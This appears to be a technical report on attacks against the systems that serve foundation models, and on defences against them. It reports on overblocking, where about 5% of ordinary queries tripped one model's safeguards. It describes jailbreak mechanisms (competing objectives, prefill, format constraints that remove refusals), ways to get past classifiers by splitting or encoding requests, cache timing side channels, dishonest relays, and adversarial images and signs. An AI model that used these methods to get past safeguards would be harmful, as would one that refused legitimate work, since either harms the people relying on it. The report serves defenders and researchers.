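# Attacks on the Inference Systems of Foundation Models, and the Defences Against Them

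## How foundation models are served and who can attack them

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad mass of text, images or other data, and that other people then use for many purposes. Inference is the process of running the trained model on a request to produce an answer. An inference system is the software, hardware and services that take the request to the model and return its output. It includes the gateway that checks a customer's key, the program that assembles the prompt, the engine and chips that run the model, the network connection that carries the answer, and the billing system. An attacker can target any of these parts. Some attacks require only the ability to send text to the model, while others require sharing a server with the model or having physical possession of the machine.

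Few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to run the largest models themselves, so most rent them from a provider over the internet. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, call this Model-as-a-Service and see it as a different security problem from the older services that sold predictions from small models. Instructions and data now reach the model through one channel, natural language. The operator has to protect the model, but a user can also use it to attack the operator. A single engine also mixes requests from many tenants (customers who share a system and have no reason to trust one another), keeps parts of their prompts in memory and meters their use.

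### The path of one request

Suppose an employee tells a company's help-desk assistant that the office VPN no longer connects. The company's application sends the provider that message along with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), passages from the handbook and old tickets, the conversation so far, and descriptions of tools the model may call, such as one that opens a ticket. Together, these are called the context.

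The parts of a model's context are ordered by fixed rules. In OpenAI's API (application programming interface, through which programs send requests), a hidden message from OpenAI comes first, then the tool definitions, the application developer's message, and the conversation with its tool results. When the model outputs a tool call, the application carries out the call, appends the result and sends the longer context back for another turn. A system that loops in this way is an agent.

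The provider's gateway receives the request, checks the caller's key, applies rate limits and content rules, and starts metering usage. It also determines how much the caller can observe. Some interfaces return only text, while others also return log-probabilities (numerical scores for the candidate words), which reveal considerably more about the model. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues for defending at the gateway because the operator can see all the traffic and use predictable tools such as blocklists and throttling, whereas a model's own weaknesses depend on its training and architecture. This is a fair argument, but only the party that runs the gateway has those tools.

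Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a number. The system prompt, the employee's question and the old ticket become a single sequence of numbers. The model takes this sequence, x₁ … xₙ, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (Xu and Parhi, 2025, *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*). The system picks one as xₙ₊₁, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

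Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, handles a request, based on its code as of August 2025. The request receives an identifier and joins a waiting queue. If several copies of the engine are running, a balancer sends the request to the least busy one, counting each waiting request as four running ones. The engine then works in short steps. At each step, a scheduler chooses which requests to include, the chips run the model once for all of them, and the engine adds the new tokens and checks whether any answer is finished.

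The model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes every token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it runs once for each further token. In both phases, the model computes two sets of numbers for each token, its keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time on memory access because each step must read all the model's weights and the cache to produce one token.

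The cache is large. For each token, its size in each layer is 2 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number), where a head is one of several attention units that run in parallel. A model with 80 layers, eight key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. vLLM allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens. When it runs out of free blocks, it may discard the cache of a lower-priority request and recompute it later.

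Decode leaves arithmetic units idle, so engines run many requests together. In a fixed batch, short requests wait until the long ones finish. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) gives this delay as the reason for continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch at every step. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) traces continuous batching to a system called ORCA.

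Batching is efficient, but it lets one user's request affect another's. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) reports that a long prefill stalls decoding for every other request in the batch until it finishes. Operators reduce these stalls by splitting long prompts into chunks, or by running prefill and decoding on separate machines, which must then transfer the KV cache between them. Speculative decoding also speeds up serving by using a method that needs little compute to guess several tokens ahead, then having the large model check the guesses in one pass. The output then arrives in bursts, which are longer where the text is easier to guess.

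Prefix caching avoids repeating prefill on text that many requests share, such as the system prompt and tool list at the start of thousands of help-desk requests. For each 16-token block, vLLM computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A match therefore means that the two prompts are identical from the start through that block, so the engine reuses the stored keys and values. An operator can add an extra value, called a salt, to the first hash so that only requests with the same salt match. Agents gain most from prefix caching. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes how each turn repeats the whole history, so only the newly appended tokens need prefill.

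A user can observe a cache hit as a shorter time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. OpenAI does not share caches between customer organisations. It also suggests that a business with many customers of its own use a separate cache key for each. Otherwise, someone could submit guesses at what another customer had sent and use cache hits to learn which were right.

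The server sends the answer back in pieces while the engine is still generating the rest. OpenAI's *Streaming events* documents a format in which these chunks arrive by server-sent events, a standard way for a web server to keep sending data over an open connection. Encryption hides the text, but anyone on the network path can still see the size and timing of the packets.

Last comes the bill. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, give the usual formula, with prices per million tokens:

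charge = (uncached input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) / 1,000,000

If the VPN question has a context of 12,000 tokens, 10,000 of them read from the cache, and an answer of 800 tokens, the charge is $0.007 at prices per million tokens of $1 for uncached input, $0.10 for cached input and $5 for output. More than half of the charge is for output. OpenAI also charges for writing to the cache. On its newer models, the rate is 1.25 times the ordinary input price for the default 30-minute lifetime, so a prefix that nobody reuses costs more with caching than without. Reasoning models generate intermediate tokens, which OpenAI bills as output although its API does not show them. A request can use its whole token allowance on these, leaving the customer with a charge and no visible answer. In all these cases, the customer is billed on token counts that someone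 else records.

### Six deployment settings

Zhou and colleagues distinguish four forms of deployment by who controls which layer: a public API, a private deployment, a deployment with an intermediary, and a decentralised or edge deployment. These categories are a little too coarse for choosing defences. A bare API and an application that fetches web pages face different attackers, and a model on its owner's phone has little in common with one whose layers run on several strangers' computers. The table therefore separates six settings.

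| Setting | Who controls what | What an outsider can send, see or alter | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The provider runs gateway, engine and model; the customer writes the prompt | Sends prompts; sees text, timing and sometimes log-probabilities; may share an engine with the victim | Weights, usage rules, other tenants' prompts, computing time |
| Application with retrieval and tools | A developer assembles the context and runs the tools; a provider usually runs the model | Types questions, or plants text in a page, e-mail or ticket that the application later fetches | Private documents, whatever the tools can do, the developer's bill |
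| Relay | A gateway or reseller passes requests on to providers, often under its own credentials | The relay's operator sees and can alter every prompt, answer and tool call, and can pick another model | Credentials, the customer's machines, the identity of the model, the bill |
| Self-hosted server | The organisation runs everything, with weights and software from elsewhere | Reaches any port that the organisation leaves open; may supply a model file or software package | The server, the prompts on it, the internal network |
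| Device or robot | The manufacturer chooses the model; whoever holds the hardware controls the rest | Opens the case and reads memory, or puts a sign before the camera or a sound before the microphone | Weights, personal data, physical safety |
| Inference split among several parties | Each party runs some layers or shards of the model | Each party sees the intermediate values that pass through its machine and can change them | Prompts, parts of the weights, correct answers |

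Relays have spread alongside coding agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of one popular relay template. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers use relays for lower prices, easier payment or models they can't buy directly in their region.

Ordinary web encryption does not protect customers from the relay. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the relay ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a second one to the provider, so it can read prompts, tool calls and any credentials in them as plain text. It can also choose the provider and the fallback, and it writes the usage record that determines the charge. Wang and Tian worry about this combination. Some interference is legitimate. Wu and colleagues mention format conversion,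 caching, and fallback models that the customer has accepted, and they caution that a difference from the official service does not by itself prove a breach of terms.

One way to restrain a relay or a provider is to run the part that handles plain text in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read or modify. The hardware signs a report of which program is running inside, and the customer's software checks this report, called an attestation, before sending anything. Xie and colleagues stress that attestation only identifies the code, so somebody must still have read it and judged it trustworthy.

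Self-hosting removes the middlemen but leaves the customer with their duties. Much serving software is designed to run on a trusted network, and *InferD* (2026) gives two examples. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the network. Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines, has a control panel that by design has no authentication, so it depends on a firewall that the operator can easily forget to set up. *InferD* also cites an internet-wide study of 320,102 publicly reachable model services, which found that authentication and encryption were widely missing.

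Attackers who target devices can usefully be classified by how close they get to the hardware. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank four levels of access. At the weakest level, the attacker can only send queries remotely. The second level gives the attacker administrator's rights over the software, and the third gives the ability to read hardware counters or run a workload beside the victim's. The strongest level is physical possession, which allows memory dumps and the use of debug ports. They note that physical possession is common where untrusted owners hold the devices that run a sensitive model. The ranking rests on properties of computers that newer models have not changed.

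### Boundaries, adversaries and goals

A setting fixes who holds which part. To turn that into a list of attackers, Zhou and colleagues draw five trust boundaries, lines at which parties who do not trust one another meet:

- Between client and interface. Whatever an outside caller learns or influences crosses here.
- Between tenants in the shared engine, where one tenant's requests can change another's response time.
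- Inside the context. The developer's instructions rank above the user's input, and both rank above text from third parties.
- Between customer and provider, or any intermediary. The customer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.
- Between the provider and its suppliers of training data, model files and software libraries.

Current models provide no way to enforce the boundary inside the context, because all three kinds of text are tokens in the same sequence. A developer who wants the ranking enforced has to do it outside the model. An operator can enforce the other boundaries directly, with a key check or a separate cache for each tenant.

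Six classes of adversary cross these lines. In the table, fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a customer's own examples. A side channel is information that leaks through timing, size, power use or shared hardware rather than through the intended output.

| Adversary | Access | Boundary | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying user | Prompts, within some budget; sees text and sometimes log-probabilities | Client–interface; inside the context | Copy the model or its data, obtain forbidden output, override the developer, use up resources |
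| Customising user | Uploads fine-tuning data through the provider's interface | Client–interface | Strip out safety training, implant a behaviour |
| Content injector | Controls a page, document, e-mail or tool response that enters the context | Inside the context | Redirect the task, carry off the context, falsify answers, raise costs |
| Side-channel observer | Measures timing on a shared engine, or watches encrypted traffic | Between tenants; client–interface | Infer other people's prompts and answers |
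| Provider or intermediary | Sees prompts, outputs and the serving configuration | Customer–provider | Read customers' data, swap the model, misreport usage |
| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files, add-on weights or loading software | Provider–supplier | Plant a backdoor, take over the host |

The rows are not ranked by strength, and one person can belong to two classes, such as a developer who fine-tunes a model and also controls the documents it retrieves. The list fits a rented service best. It has no class for a thief who steals a laptop or an intruder who finds a server's control port open, and Zhou and colleagues exclude general cloud and hardware security unless it relates to model serving. The access levels of Banerjee and colleagues are a better guide for such cases.

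Zhou and colleagues sort what attackers threaten into six security goals. Two concern secrecy. One covers the model and the application built on it (weights, architecture, system prompts), and the other covers users and their data, including secrecy from the provider where the contract requires it. Another goal, behavioural integrity, means that the model follows its provider's policy and gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's. A jailbreak violates this goal through a user input that makes a model do what its provider trained or instructed it to refuse. Indirect prompt injection violates it through instructions that a third party places in content an application later feeds to its model. Availability and cost requires that the service keep responding and that expenses stay bounded when someone sends hostile input. Accountability and provenance requires that people can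 trace outputs and models to their source and audit what happened.

The sixth goal, service integrity, comes from the commercial relationship: the customer should get the model and the bill in the contract. Zhou and colleagues consider it missing from earlier taxonomies and define it formally. Let M be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers. Then for every request x in the workload

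D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(x) = π(τ(x)).

S(x) and M(x) are probability distributions over complete outputs, including hidden reasoning. D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between chips or batches. τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price, and c(x) is the amount billed. The definition also requires that the model files execute only the declared computation.

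A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model violates the condition on D, and one that reports a false token count violates the condition on price. Padding, in which a provider generates needless hidden reasoning but counts it truthfully, is subtler. The bill is correct by the formula, so padding violates the definition only because D covers the hidden tokens as well. A customer can't detect any of these violations by looking at individual answers, since one answer provides very little information about a distribution.

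### Where training-time attacks come in

Customising users and supply-chain attackers do much of their work before any request arrives, so this report has to define which attacks count as inference-time. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) defines an inference-time attack as one that goes through the model's input interface during deployment and needs no access to the weights or the training process. It therefore excludes 414 training-phase attack types found in its corpus of 932 papers. This definition suits a catalogue of hostile prompts, but it is too narrow for an inference system. It would also exclude a dishonest relay, or another user of the same system who times its responses, because neither needs to put anything hostile into the prompt.

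Sorting attacks by phase also has problems. Xu and Parhi classify planting false texts in a retrieval database as a training-phase attack, alongside poisoning training data. Zhou and colleagues attribute the same attack to the content injector. Their classification is more practical for a defender, because the attack changes no weights and the false text does its damage when the application retrieves it.

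A practical way to distinguish attacks on serving from attacks on training is by where they take effect. A model file that runs code when a server loads it is an attack on the serving pipeline, no matter who prepared it or when. The same applies to a hidden trigger in the weights that a particular request activates, and to fine-tuning data that a customer uploads to a live service. The methods for getting poisoned data into a training set belong to the security of training.

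### The same help desk in four places

The company's assistant starts out on a public API. Its nearest potential attackers are the staff, or anyone who has got into a staff account, who can type whatever they like. The next nearest are people who can get text into a ticket or a handbook page, which includes anyone with an e-mail account if the help desk accepts tickets by e-mail. Other tenants share the provider's engine, someone on the network path may watch the packets, and the provider sees everything and issues the bill. How seriously to take the provider as an attacker is a judgement about contracts and reputation. A large provider has much to lose from cheating, but the customer has few ways to check.

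Then the company moves to a relay to save money. Everyone on the old list stays on it, and the relay's operator joins them, along with anyone who breaks into the relay. The tool calls matter most, because if the assistant can reset passwords, a party that can rewrite the model's output on its way back can insert a reset request, and the application cannot tell that the model never made it. Wu and colleagues also point out that when several intermediaries handle a request, a fault may be visible in the final response without it being clear which intermediary caused it.

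OpenAI separates caches by organisation, but a relay can undo this protection. The kind of relay Xie and colleagues describe sends its customers' requests through a pool of provider accounts that it manages, so unrelated customers may share one organisation's cache unless the relay sets a separate key for each of them.

Suppose the company next buys its own server and runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The provider, the relay and outside tenants are no longer potential attackers. Departments still share the serving engine, so a curious employee might time the cache to learn what the personnel office has been asking. The supply chain becomes a much more direct risk, because the company now chooses the model file and the engine itself, and a malicious file would run on its own hardware. Strangers who scan the internet for open ports are a new threat, and whether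 they can do harm depends almost entirely on the firewall and the login. The company no longer pays by the token, so inflated usage causes delays instead of fraudulent charges, because one user with enormous prompts slows down everyone else.

Finally, the company puts a small model on every staff laptop. Users no longer share an engine, so they cannot time one another's requests. If the documents are on the laptop too, no stream of answers crosses the network for an eavesdropper to measure. But without a central gateway, the company has no common rate limit and no single log in which to notice an attack. The weights, along with whatever the model learned from the company's fine-tuning, now sit on hundreds of machines that employees carry home and sometimes lose. A thief or a determined employee has the physical access that Banerjee and colleagues place at the top of their scale. Tools that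 once ran on a server under a restricted account may now run with the employee's own permissions.

Both a person who types into the assistant and a person whose text the assistant retrieves can attack it in all four arrangements, so changing where the model runs does not protect against either.

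## Crafted user inputs: text, images and audio

Anyone who can send input to a model can try to find an input that makes it behave in a way its developer did not want. The model's weights stay fixed during inference, so the attacker changes only the input. Someone can attack a robot this way by putting a sticker on a road sign, without having an account on any system.

### Why a small change can flip an answer

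An image classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, and ordinary photographs often lie surprisingly close to one. An attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)  with  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the classifier and ε is a limit on the size of the change, usually low enough that people notice nothing.

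Tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output because their effects add up across many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 5 points above "dog", and this difference is a weighted sum of those numbers with weights of about 0.01. Moving every number by 1/255 in the harmful direction lowers the difference by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which changes the label to "dog". Deep networks behave enough like weighted sums under small input changes for the same thing to happen.

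The harmful direction is easiest to find when the attacker has the model's weights. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) call this a white-box setting in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees. They can try many variations, or work out the change on a similar public model and hope it transfers to the target.

Text can't be changed by as little as one part in 255, as a pixel can, so attackers swap whole characters, words or phrases. A language model also has no fixed set of labels to target, but attackers can change its answer by shifting the probabilities of the first few words. The model generates each token based on the ones before it, so those first words largely determine whether the rest is a refusal.

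### Why safety training leaves gaps

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and jailbreaks exploit the limits of that training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways the training fails, and its explanation is the most widely used.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of failure competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. For example, the prompt may include a harmless instruction about the form of the answer that rules out the usual wording of a refusal. The model follows this instruction because training penalised refusing harmless instructions. Once it has begun to comply, it carries on, because an abrupt switch to refusing would be an unlikely continuation of the text.

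The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a harmful request in an unusual encoding or format without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 through an ordinary chat interface, with no access to the system prompt or message history. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on every request in a set of 32 from the developers' safety tests, and on more than 96% of all requests evaluated. Their ablations are better evidence for the mechanism than these success rates. GPT-4 no longer showed the harmful behaviour when they kept the structure of an attack but replaced its required opening with a neutral greeting. When they reversed the rules that had discouraged refusal, no request in the set succeeded. However, they counted any on-topic answer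 as a success, whether or not it was accurate, so the percentages overstate how much usable help an attacker would have received.

Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it according to which domains of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed when combined, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

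Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise an attacker can use an ability that the model has but the safety mechanisms lack.

### Families of jailbreak and the access they need

Most published jailbreaks belong to one of four families, though attackers mix them.

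| Family | Why it works | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | An automated search finds text that makes a compliant opening more likely | Weights of the target or of a similar public model for the search; a text box to use the result |
| Rewriting by another model | An attacking model rephrases the request, reads the reply and tries again | Many queries with text replies |
| Long or multi-turn conversations | Earlier text makes compliance look like the natural continuation, or each step asks for only a little more | Ordinary chat, sometimes with a very long context |
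| Misuse of API features | The caller writes the start of the answer or restricts which tokens the model may use | An API that offers those features |

Optimised strings attracted attention because they transferred between models. Kapoor and colleagues describe strings that researchers computed on open models and that also worked on commercial ones. Such strings often look like gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch many of them, but it does little against attacks rewritten as fluent text. Transfer remains a concern. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems.

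Tests that try each request only once can miss attacks that work over a longer conversation. The networking company Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. With multiple turns, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. Three Amazon Nova models, however, resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single-turn ones. The multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, but a customer of an application built on that model could not tell which mode the developer had chosen.

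API features give the caller control that a chat window does not. Some interfaces accept a prefill, an opening that the caller writes and the model continues as its own answer. Others constrain the output to a format, such as a list of permitted values. The engine sets the probability of every token the format excludes to zero and rescales the rest. If a refusal had 99% of the probability and the format excludes it, the options that shared the remaining 1% now share 100%. A provider can withdraw prefill or limit the formats it accepts. It can also check the finished text with a separate classifier, which works the same way however the engine selected the tokens.

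### Classifiers around the model

A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small component attached to the main one, that labels inputs or outputs as harmful. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another that checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" defining harmful and permissible categories of content, used it to generate synthetic examples, and trained the classifiers on them. Developers can revise the constitution when a new threat appears.

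That system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor. It also had a structural weakness because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless without the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

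The successor reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, it uses a linear probe, which reads the activations (internal numbers) that the protected model has already produced. At token t the probe calculates

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where ψₜ contains the activations, W and b are learned values, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word would not block a harmless answer. In operation the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. A probe also goes some way towards the parity that Wei and colleagues asked for, because it works from the protected model's own processing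 of a disguised request.

Outside testers attacked four designs with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first | High-risk flaws found | Production traffic refused |
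|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that answers all eight questions at that level of detail. But at the first design's rate of flaws, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original system, but it was already down to 0.073% in the researchers' own rebuilt version of that system.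 Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These classifiers protect a model only in deployments that run them. Customers of a public API get the provider's classifiers, usually with no say in how strict they are. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the safety training in the weights but has to install any classifiers itself. Anyone with the weights can also remove that training by further fine-tuning. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, but this becomes less precise when hundreds of strangers share one account through a relay.

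### How well current models resist

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. According to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request that the cyber classifiers flag. Anthropic's automated attackers had up to 400 turns to get help with offensive cyber tasks and could rewind whenever a safeguard blocked them. SC Media reports that they succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unrepresentative, and said it had seen no success on more realistic ones. A public bounty involving about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks but no universal one. In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable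 5.1.

OpenAI has strengthened both the model's own refusals and the layers around it. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the classifiers and later account monitoring to catch. OpenAI says the improvement also holds over longer interactions.

Outside testers report more mixed results. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn use with tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal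 jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Cost is more useful than a success rate to someone choosing a provider, because they can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. All four were leading models when FAR.AI tested them in July, so the difference in cost also shows how much security depends on the developer.

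Comparing the other figures is hard, partly because people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5 launched, and that Anthropic denied it was real. The US government then restricted foreign access to the model after a report of another jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read that report, told Techzine that it described an ordinary request to repair code, not a jailbreak. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Automated grading also introduces errors. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with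 7,826 harmful aims, counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree.

Making a model more resistant to attack can also make it refuse more legitimate work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that roughly 5% of ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's safeguards, a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their weapons classifier. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software flaws, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some benign requests to catch more of the harmful ones. It has since reduced this overblocking in some areas. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 85% in August, though virology and toxicology are still blocked.

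### Images and sound

A vision-language model uses an encoder to turn an image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. Images therefore give an attacker another way past safety training. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both of Wei and colleagues' explanations to these attacks. A model may refuse a written request but answer it when part of it is given as an image, because its safety training covered fewer such cases.

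Many products use encoders that are public or resemble public ones. An attacker can therefore adjust an image on their own computer until a public encoder represents it as something else, then send it to a model whose weights they have never seen. Kapoor and colleagues describe such attacks on systems that place text, images and audio in one shared representation space.

These images transfer between models much better when the goal is to make a model misdescribe a picture than when it is to jailbreak the model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) tested more than 40 open models and found that images built to jailbreak one model rarely jailbroke another, even when both used the same vision encoder. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) made GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 misdescribe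 pictures more than 90% of the time, using only public encoders to prepare the images. Those models have since been replaced, but the difference is plausible, because a misdescription only requires the target's encoder to represent the image much as the public encoders do, whereas a jailbreak also has to overcome the particular language model's training. Misdescription is the greater concern for applications that use a model to check identity documents or moderate photographs.

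Attackers can also exploit preprocessing. Services often shrink large images before the model receives them, and some shrinking methods rely mostly on a small fraction of the pixels. An attacker who controls those pixels can make an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows something different once shrunk. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, on targets that included Google's Gemini command-line tool. The hidden content can carry a third party's instructions, which the next section covers. Operators can refuse oversized images or use a shrinking method that averages all the pixels, and they should show users the reduced image that the model will receive.

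Attackers can craft audio in similar ways. Kapoor and colleagues describe a white-box attack that altered a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as any phrase the attacker chose. Later researchers placed the changes where louder sounds keep people from hearing them, and others searched for effective changes with only black-box access. Some voice attacks need no signal processing. One used a spoken fictional story to get past the safety training of GPT models, much as a typed story might. A service can transcribe speech and run its text classifier on the transcript. This helps against spoken stories but less against altered audio, because the transcriber and the model may interpret the same recording differently.

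### Signs and patches in the physical world

An altered object has to keep fooling the model as distance, angle and light change, and the attacker cannot adjust each pixel that the camera records. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested this with black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had full access to a classifier that recognised 17 types of US road sign with 91% accuracy, and they wanted it to label the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It did so in every photograph they took from a set of fixed distances and angles. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of sampled frames. A majority vote over frames would have made the error more reliable.

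The experiment tested a small classifier alone, without the maps, tracking and other sensors of a complete vehicle. These remain the most practical defence, since a sticker that fools a camera does not change a map. A further weakness has since appeared in robots that use vision-language models to plan their actions, because they can read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used signs with written commands to redirect such systems in simulated driving and drone tasks and on a small real vehicle. The attacker needed no access to the robot beyond placing a sign in its field of view.

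### What certified defences can guarantee

Most defences rest on the failure of known attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works for large image classifiers. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up p₂, the answer cannot change for any alteration of total size below

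R = (s / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64. More noise can widen the guarantee but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size below 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A single pixel that goes from black to white already exceeds that limit, so the guarantee does not cover a sticker. Each answer also takes many runs of the model.

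For text, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposes removing tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and running a safety filter on each version. If an attacker has added up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the d + 1 versions is the original request, so the filter will catch the attack whenever it would have caught the original. The guarantee is therefore no better than the filter, and each extra version is another chance to block a harmless prompt. The guarantee also covers only added text, because deleting tokens can't recover a request that another model has completely reworded.

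## Instructions hidden in retrieved content and tool results

An application that reads e-mail, tickets or web pages passes text to its model from people who may not have an account with the application. If one of them includes an instruction in that text, the model may follow it.

All the text in a context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, whether it comes from the developer, the employee or a stranger's ticket. Special tokens usually mark where each part begins, and training teaches the model to use them. But the model computes each new token from the keys and values of all the earlier ones, including the ticket's, and nothing in that computation stops low-ranking text from changing what the model does next. A database avoids this problem by accepting a command and its data separately, so a customer's name can never run as a command. A developer can't separate a ticket in this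 way, because the model has to interpret the ticket to be useful.

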